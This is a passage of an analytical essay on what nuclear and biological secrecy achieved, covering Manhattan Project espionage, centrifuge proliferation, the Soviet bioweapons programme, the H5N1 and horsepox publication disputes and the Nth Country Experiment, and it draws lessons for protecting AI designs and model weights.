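In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. For example, many of their best physicists had fled. Hatz reports that Grace also credited Szilard's efforts with encouraging later censorship and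 making physicists more aware of what their work could lead to.

### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves took over the American bomb programme in September 1942. He relied on compartmentalization, which means giving people only the information they need for their jobs. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak and about 500,000 in total, and most didn't know what they were making. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, didn't appear on maps. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how families arrived there under code names and lived behind fences while the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world.

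The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that Groves meant this system to keep the bomb secret from Germany and its allies, the Soviet Union, Congress, the public and even most of his own scientists. He was particularly worried that Congress would discover the huge budget and cut it off. The system worked well against the enemy and Americans but failed against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally.

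One reason was that the FBI and Army intelligence, which did not get along, shared the job of catching spies. Vetting could also go badly wrong. In August 1940 an Army intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. His report, quoted in The New York Review of Books, called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and described Szilard as very pro-German. But Fermi had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, and Szilard was terrified of the Germans.

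Keeping information from colleagues also caused problems. In 1941 a British committee sent the Americans a report showing that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who then ran the American programme, filed it away, and his scientists didn't see it for five months. President Roosevelt later decided that the scientists should not advise on how to use the bomb. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject. At Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee where the project enriched uranium, secrecy kept some safety information from people who needed it.

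Secrecy also prevented outside review. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues did calculations that convinced both them and him that it couldn't. They were right, but nobody outside the project checked their work, and they had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to build. In 1954, an error in a different Los Alamos calculation led the Castle Bravo test to explode with three times the predicted force.

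### Fuchs, Hall and the end of the monopoly

Compartmentalization offered little protection against the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, because both needed to know about the bomb to do their jobs. Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, began spying out of communist conviction. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He later said that he had worried about the balance of power.

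Soviet officials suspected that the Americans might be feeding them false information, so it helped to have two sources, Fuchs and Hall, whose accounts they could compare. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Other spies supplied information on uranium enrichment and reactors, and by one Soviet estimate, the total came to 10,000 typewritten pages.

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might take as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science for the government, guessed in 1944 that it would take three or four years. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

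Historians also disagree about how much of that speed was due to espionage. According to Ord, the usual estimate is that it saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes says two, mainly because they learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than in August 1945. David Holloway thinks in *Stalin and the Bomb* that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so he puts the saving at two to three years. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that it may have given them certainty without saving any time.

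All these figures are counterfactual estimates. Gordin's doubt is useful, but checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so it is hard to believe that the Soviet Union saved no time. If it saved between one and three years, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to between five and seven.

Even a short extension of the American nuclear monopoly might have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed. The historians John Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev think he agreed partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the United States.

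For years the Americans didn't know they had lost the secret. They identified Fuchs in 1949 by decoding Soviet cables, long after he had handed over the design. The cables also exposed Hall, but he never faced trial, because prosecutors couldn't use the evidence without revealing that the United States was reading Soviet messages. A government that plans around its lead can therefore overestimate it for years.

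### What the Americans published and what they classified

One of the most important secrets was that a bomb could work at all. Before 1945, any government that considered building one risked spending a fortune for nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. The United States could have avoided this loss of capability secrecy only by never using or testing the bomb. Some of that secrecy had been lost even earlier, because Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists were no longer publishing in the journals and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

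Groves expected the scientists to start talking once they went home, so he commissioned an official account from the physicist Henry Smyth. The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained in general terms how the project had enriched uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked and certain other technical details. The report made clear to everyone on the project what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing.

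Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already told them most of it. Gordin considers it more useful, as a general guide and introduction for the thousands of engineers and workers who had to build the plants. Both may be right, since a government can show stolen documents to only a few trusted people but can give a published book to everyone.

The editing also revealed information. The first version mentioned a problem in running reactors that the Americans had meant to leave out, so they removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem was important.

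Congress then gave nuclear secrecy a permanent legal basis. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The law came too late to keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union. It also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

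Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, regard the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They suggest that born secrecy may have helped indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them. This is weak evidence for secrecy because a bomb requires material as well as knowledge, and the small number of nuclear states doesn't show which of these the others lacked. Mark and Scher also think American courts would probably presume that a ban on publishing AI research is unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

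### Why governments turned to guarding material

Judging by cost, the hardest part of the Manhattan Project was producing the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 60% of the money, and Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, took another 20%. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. A country that had stolen all the knowledge at Los Alamos would still have needed its own plants to produce the uranium or plutonium.

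Bombs need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the right kind. The rest is chemically identical, so increasing the share of the useful kind, called enrichment, takes a great deal of work. Plutonium is much easier to separate, but a country has to make it in a reactor first. For many years nobody could produce either material without large, conspicuous plants. Knowledge was a much weaker barrier. By the 1960s a few young physicists with no access to secrets had produced a credible bomb design in the Nth Country Experiment.

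A shortage of uranium was already slowing the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, although this advantage couldn't have lasted for ever because low-grade ore is common. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is roughly the lowest of the usual estimates of the time saved by espionage.

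Secrecy and control of material also depended on each other. Gordin notes that the low-grade ore available to the Soviets was good enough to make plutonium but would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build. So when spies told the Soviets about plutonium, American control of high-grade ore became less useful.

Ord's dates for the first tests show what happened once a rival had its own plants and experts:

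| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the fission bomb but only one year behind with the far more powerful fusion bomb, or three counting to its first true fusion test in 1955. Britain's delay also shrank, from seven years to five. France and China took much longer, but the dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from differences in money, industry and political will.

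### Centrifuges and the Khan network

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The wartime programmes tried this method and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work, and it was about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Ord says the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The wartime teams had apparently failed because they settled on a basic design too early.

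European companies later guarded their centrifuges as commercial and military secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a private Dutch firm that supplied Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He had routine access to secret documents because he translated them as part of his job. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan needed roughly another decade before it could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

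The buyers still had much to do after they got the designs. Iran bought its first centrifuge plans in 1987 but didn't have a linked group of machines enriching uranium until 2006. Libya never got a plant working. It agreed to give up its weapons programmes in 2003, and its centrifuge parts ended up at Oak Ridge, as the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* mentions.

A state might not need a supplier like Khan, however. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help and without materials that export controls can stop. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on previously secret documents. According to MIT News, he found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped those programmes.

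Kemp is worried because uranium can now be enriched on a much smaller scale. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes him comparing early enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a centrifuge plant of the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant, which would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million. If he is right, a bomb still requires fissile material, but producing it is no longer easy to see or prevent. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

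Others give supply controls more credit. According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, this dispute has divided American nuclear experts since 1945. Supporters of controls can point to Iran's 19 years, Libya's failure, and Iraq, which spent heavily on imported centrifuge technology in the 1980s and still hadn't produced enough material for a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But Iraq had also revived a Manhattan Project enrichment method, using information that had been public for decades, and export officials had stopped watching for that method.

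These cases don't directly refute Kemp, because Khan's customers were trying to copy a European centrifuge, whereas Kemp's claim is about a simpler one that a country develops for itself. Kemp also asks whether controls would have stopped a determined state, while supporters of controls ask whether the state took longer or paid more. A policy that fails to stop a state can still delay it by ten years, in which its government may fall or change its mind. Kemp's list of past programmes would also miss any country that never started one because it expected to have trouble getting the parts.

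Supply controls have probably delayed countries that depended on imports, and had much less effect on those that could manage without them. Kemp's strongest evidence may be that many more states could build centrifuges than the nine that have nuclear weapons. If nearly all of those states could also build weapons, most have chosen not to. Controls may still influence that choice by making a programme slower and easier to detect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, may influence it too.

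### What carries over to AI

Ord warns that even security like that of Los Alamos would leave AI rivals close behind. He bases this on the record of espionage against the American and British programmes, estimating that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that developers have to do safety work alongside their work on more powerful systems, not after it.

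The range of two months to two years comes from a single, unusually successful spying campaign. Many educated people in the 1930s and 1940s sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was also a wartime ally. Ord acknowledges this objection but guesses that spying will remain very effective. Spies today might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe that software should be open. Companies also can't isolate their staff as Groves did. AI Frontiers reports that by some counts nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and that engineers unwilling to live under such restrictions could work for someone else.

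The bombing of Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb could be built. Similarly, when a company releases an AI model that can do something new, it shows competitors that the capability is possible and worth paying for, even if the design stays secret. The company could avoid this by keeping the model to itself, but then it would give up the income, and the public wouldn't know what the company had.

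The nuclear comparison fits a stolen AI design better than stolen model weights. The Soviets had most of the plutonium bomb design in 1945 and still needed four years to build the plants, produce the material and train the people. A stolen AI design might impose a similar wait, since the thief would have to assemble the chips and data and learn the tacit skills needed to train a model. A thief who stole the weights and had the hardware to run them wouldn't face that wait, because weights are the finished product and, unlike a finished bomb, can be copied.

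How much a stolen design helps a rival depends on why the leader is ahead. If the leader has a simple insight that its rivals lack, a spy can pass it on in a short conversation, much as the idea of plutonium reached Moscow. If the lead comes mostly from having more chips, the spy has less to steal. A lead can also come from the thousands of small engineering choices that make a large training run work. These are harder to pass on than a single insight, but the 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project show that spies can carry that sort of detail too.

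Secrecy can also make cooperation harder. Hatz describes work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on early attempts to control nuclear weapons. They argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and undermine the trust that agreements need. They count excessive secrecy among the reasons support faded for the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology.

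Controlling advanced chips is the AI equivalent of guarding nuclear material rather than knowledge. But chips, unlike highly enriched uranium, have many ordinary uses, so governments can't just lock them up. The history of the centrifuge also suggests that controls on chips may not work for long. In about 20 years, enrichment went from plants that used as much electricity as a large city to equipment that fits in a cafeteria. If algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute needed for a given result as fast as Aschenbrenner calculated, limits on chips would delay a competitor for less time than the nuclear record suggests, unless governments kept lowering the compute threshold for those limits.

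## What restricting biological knowledge achieved

After the Soviet Union obtained the design of the atomic bomb, the United States and its allies could still try to control uranium and plutonium. Biology has few materials that can be controlled this way, and most people who study dangerous microbes are civilians in medicine or farming who normally publish their findings. Governments that want to prevent biological weapons therefore depend more on controlling information and on trusting each other's promises. The Soviet promise failed because nobody had the right to check it. Scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether to publish particular discoveries.

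### A weapons programme hidden behind a treaty

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the American and Soviet negotiators dropped two provisions from the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

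That programme violated the Convention from 1975, when the treaty came into force. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect it. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, which later helped foreign experts disprove the official story. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then traced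 the spores to the military facility. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from it, animals had died further along the same line, and the wind had been blowing that way shortly before the outbreak.

The West learned about the wider programme mainly because the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989. Western leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents showing that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme while he was denying it. The military was also lying to Gorbachev about it. When Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, brought the deputy foreign minister a draft reply to a Western complaint, the deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a University of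 Maryland (2013) presentation.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military sites to visits, then drew out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. Foreign aid programmes had more success with the Biopreparat and agricultural facilities, because funders gained access to the sites they paid for. Leitenberg found that virtually no proliferation had resulted from the Soviet programme.

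So the Convention restrained countries that meant to comply, but it also helped one country hide its violations. American agencies suspected the right explanation for Sverdlovsk early on, but couldn't prove it without inspections. An agreement to limit AI development would have the same weakness if its members could keep their capabilities secret from each other and from inspectors.

The Soviet programme drew on two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and apparently copied technical details from reports that the Defense Department had carelessly made public. Nearly all the later Soviet research followed directions already visible in the American programme. Stricter American secrecy about design might therefore have slowed the Soviet programme.

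But the FBI and the US Army were also feeding Soviet intelligence false information. For more than a year after the United States had given up its biological weapons, a double agent reported that it still had a secret programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. It easily could have, just as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had led the United States to build more of its own.

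### When true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, one of several kinds the paper distinguishes. The general idea that fission could make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable reader can work out the details. Pointing out an especially dangerous possibility that is already public is an attention hazard. A censor who removes the data from a paper may therefore leave the idea in it and draw more attention to both.

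Clumsy suppression can backfire in another way, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable, as Soviet scientists did when American physicists stopped publishing. Bostrom also suggests that secrets may leak faster as a lead grows, and that a country may be unable to hide weapons more than about one generation ahead of its rival's. A leader that speeds up would then extend its lead only slightly, and both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner.

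Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that how much to withhold depends on who might misuse the information. A few sophisticated enemies probably know an easily discovered fact already or will soon find it, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, discovering the same fact may be an obstacle that many of them could never get past. They also advise being most careful with the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project, which may be a skill or a general technique rather than an experimental result.

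This reasoning weakens the case for keeping AI designs secret. Other large laboratories are the competitors most able to use a frontier training method, and they are also the most likely to rediscover it. A small criminal group would be less likely to find the method, but it couldn't afford the training run, so stolen weights would be much more useful to it.

Two of the cases Lewis and colleagues discuss concern warnings. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The virus is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government favoured publication partly to warn other groups, who might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts also credited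 the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

In 2013, another team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. The team withheld the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made a false alarm harder to correct. An AI laboratory that hides the details of a suspected defect could also be slow to discover that the Defect isn't real, or could wrongly believe that it has fixed a real one.

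### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and 2018, 454 of them fatal. The virus did not spread reliably from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States found that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

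The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions, including that the virus could become transmissible, but leaving out details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. People involved called it the first of its kind, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

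The journals agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to give the full results to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work, which they later extended. At a WHO meeting in February, 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, supported a longer halt followed by full publication, as CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports. By late March, American officials still hadn't found a secure way to share the details.

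The board then reconsidered. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

- The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic. The majority also feared that censorship by the United States would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating.
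- The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research. It doubted that the mutations would be of much immediate use, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Watching for laboratory mutations might even distract officials from different ones arising in nature.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, endorsed publication in April. The Dutch government delayed Fouchier's paper under its export-control laws, but both papers had appeared by mid-2012. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper, but this is only weak evidence that publishing was safe, since such attacks are extremely rare.

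Redaction failed largely for practical reasons. The board saw the papers only after the scientists had done the work, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The government then had only a few months to invent a system for sharing secrets with laboratories around the world. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) also acknowledged that assessments of such research depend on "informed but subjective judgments." AI developers have an easier task when they need to share details with only one outside reader, as when Anthropic gave METR access. If many competitors need the details of a safety technique, developers face the same problem as the biologists.

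### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016, researchers in Canada told a WHO committee that they had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from synthetic DNA. According to Berger (2018), they said it had taken six months and $100,000. Nobody considered horsepox a threat, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected before vaccination eradicated it. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the work in January 2018.

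Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended their synthesis of horsepox virus and argued that it showed probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology. In their view, governments needed to know that eradicating a disease no longer guaranteed it would stay gone. CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* reports that Evans also said the paper describing the synthesis contained nothing that wasn't "well-known in the field". A committee at the journal that published the paper unanimously decided that the possible benefits for vaccines outweighed the risks.

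Critics replied that the same techniques would apply directly to smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said that the research had crossed a red line. Even if each step was already known, the horsepox paper collected the steps in one place. The claimed benefit also looked weaker when it emerged that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of the virus. Seth Lederman, whose company sponsored the research, told NPR in a report carried by KPBS (2018) that he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known he could get a natural sample.

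The critics have the stronger argument against publishing the instructions, because the sponsor's main reason for making the virus was based on a mistake. But withholding the paper would have protected less than it seemed to, because the work had become public in 2017 and anyone interested already knew that a small team could make the virus cheaply.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the case is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take a step alone, so whether it is taken depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. Suppose 100 teams could do a harmful experiment and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation applies to secrecy, because one careless holder can release what all the others have kept secret.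 An approval process covering every team would have helped, but NTI's *Risky Business* points out that there was no clear or routine one before publication.

### What written instructions leave out

Published information has not made biological weapons easy to build, probably in large part because building them also takes tacit knowledge. Scientists learn to spot and correct problems in an experiment mostly by working beside people who already can. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, which is based on extensive interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bioweapons programmes have been slow and expensive and have rarely met their goals, however much money they had.

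The Soviet programme fits this argument. When its managers moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to get production working, even though they had the documents and help from people who had made the weapon before. After 1972 the programme's main purpose was to apply genetic engineering to weapons, but according to Leitenberg, its stockpiles still contained only traditional strains in 1990.

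Iraq had government funding and trained scientists, but by the Gulf War it had produced only poor-quality biological agents. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that secrecy added to the difficulties of covert bioweapons programmes, because people who are hiding their work can't freely consult outsiders and may not be allowed to talk to each other. An AI laboratory that stops its research teams from sharing their work with each other would probably have similar difficulties. It might lose part of the lead it was trying to protect, and its safety researchers might not hear about problems that another team had noticed.

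The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that bomb design depends on judgement that designers pass on in person. Countries with plans or experienced staff still had to redo much of the work. They suggested that if design work stopped for long enough, the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons, even if the documents survived.

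This evidence is limited because programmes also fail from bad management, political interference or lack of interest, and historians can't easily separate these causes from missing skills. *Bioweapons proliferation* argues that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are too crude for judging the threat, partly because biological techniques keep improving and spreading. Methods that once required years of practice can become commercial services. The horsepox team, for example, bought its DNA from a company. But its members were experienced virologists, so their speed is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

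### Why software gives less protection

Running a working computer program takes no manual skill. An engineer who copies the code and the model weights gets an exact duplicate, whereas a biologist who follows a colleague's protocol may fail for reasons that neither can identify. Mistakes in software often show up within minutes and take little effort to correct, so a competitor can learn by trial and error much faster than a weapons programme can.

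AI development still depends partly on tacit knowledge, because large training runs are too expensive to repeat often and much of the know-how concerns hardware and scale. This protection is weakest against the competitors that matter most, because they already employ people who have trained frontier models.

AI systems may weaken the protection that remains. A model can answer a beginner's questions at every step and suggest why something failed, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. In biology, it still can't handle the materials for the beginner or see everything that happens at the bench. A 2026 laboratory trial tested how much AI help improves what novices achieve. In software, an AI system can do the task itself, so someone who steals the weights of an automated AI researcher needs much less skill of their own.

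### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

American policy has moved from editing finished papers towards deciding which experiments the government will pay for. A new policy on high-risk biological research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order giving his science office 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but the replacement took more than 14 months.

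The US policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Broadly, this means work that could make a biological agent more harmful, such as by helping it spread or escape immunity, and that could have serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy can apply to any biological agent rather than mainly to those on a list. An independent body must review borderline projects. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the policy, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it prohibits experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

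Deciding in advance what is dangerous has proved difficult. In July 2025, NIH suspended 40 projects under the executive order. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and almost nothing on viruses. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, and all 40 remained suspended under the new policy, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, is quoted in the same article as warning that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and one of Lewis's co-authors, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

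Funding rules also apply only to people who want the funding. The American government would need new legislation to manage the risks of privately funded research. This gap is serious for AI because private companies pay for most frontier development, so a ban on grants would hardly affect them.

Governments can also look for misuse at the point where information becomes a physical thing. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A 2024 American framework required recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen, and the 2025 order called for revising it. Screening could stop an unskilled buyer even if the relevant genome is public, but a customer may find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening resembles chip controls more than design secrecy, since it restricts something people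 need to use the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

Developers of biological AI models have tried withholding information from the model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model Evo 2, which it released openly in 2025. Someone with the weights can still train such a model on the missing data if those data are public, so filtering gives more lasting protection when the data are hard to get. Some researchers have therefore proposed controlling access to a small class of especially dangerous new data and leaving most biological data open. This would again require a secure channel for sharing information, which the American government couldn't set up in 2012, but this time there would be time to build it before the next dispute.

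Wain-Hobson notes that the 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The policy also sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

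## Experiments in reconstructing a withheld design

Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the design of the atomic bomb, so its four-year delay in building one doesn't show how long the secret would have lasted against people working only from published information. A weapons laboratory tested this in the 1960s by asking newcomers to design a bomb. A similar, unintended test has since taken place in AI, where outsiders rebuilt models that their developers had partly kept secret.

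### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and American analysts called whichever country came next the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American warheads, wanted to know how hard it would be for such a country to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory tested this. The government has declassified the report but blacked out most of the technical content and the formal conclusions.

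The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, to work on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The three had studied radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium, and none had worked on weapons. At his job interview, Selden tried to mention everything he knew about nuclear physics and thought it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

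The three had to design a bomb powerful enough to change a small country's foreign relations. They could use any unclassified source and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experimental results, but the staff volunteered nothing and used only techniques from the open literature. The three needed security clearances to read their own work, because their ideas were "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they were conceived. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression could have revealed whether they were on the right track.

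The physicists still picked up some hints. In autumn 1965 a secretary rushed around the building to collect seminar notices that someone had handed out before the subject was declassified. The physicists learned from the commotion that the subject mattered to the laboratory, although they already had some idea of it.

The experiment ended on 10 April 1967, when the laboratory "tested" the design by calculating what it would have done. The committee gave a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The work took three person-years over two and a half years, and almost half of that effort went into the final report and other documents, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

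The laboratory judged the experiment a success. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson later recalled hearing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima. But two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design thought the group's confidence in the predicted explosive power was unwarranted, and some of the group's figures differed from the results of the laboratory's own computer codes.

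Three person-years could be too high or too low an estimate of what a real country would need. The group chose the harder of the two known kinds of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and believed it could have finished the other kind much sooner. Its members also couldn't discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues, and at first they put off asking questions for fear of looking foolish. But a weapons laboratory did their calculations, and they were unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

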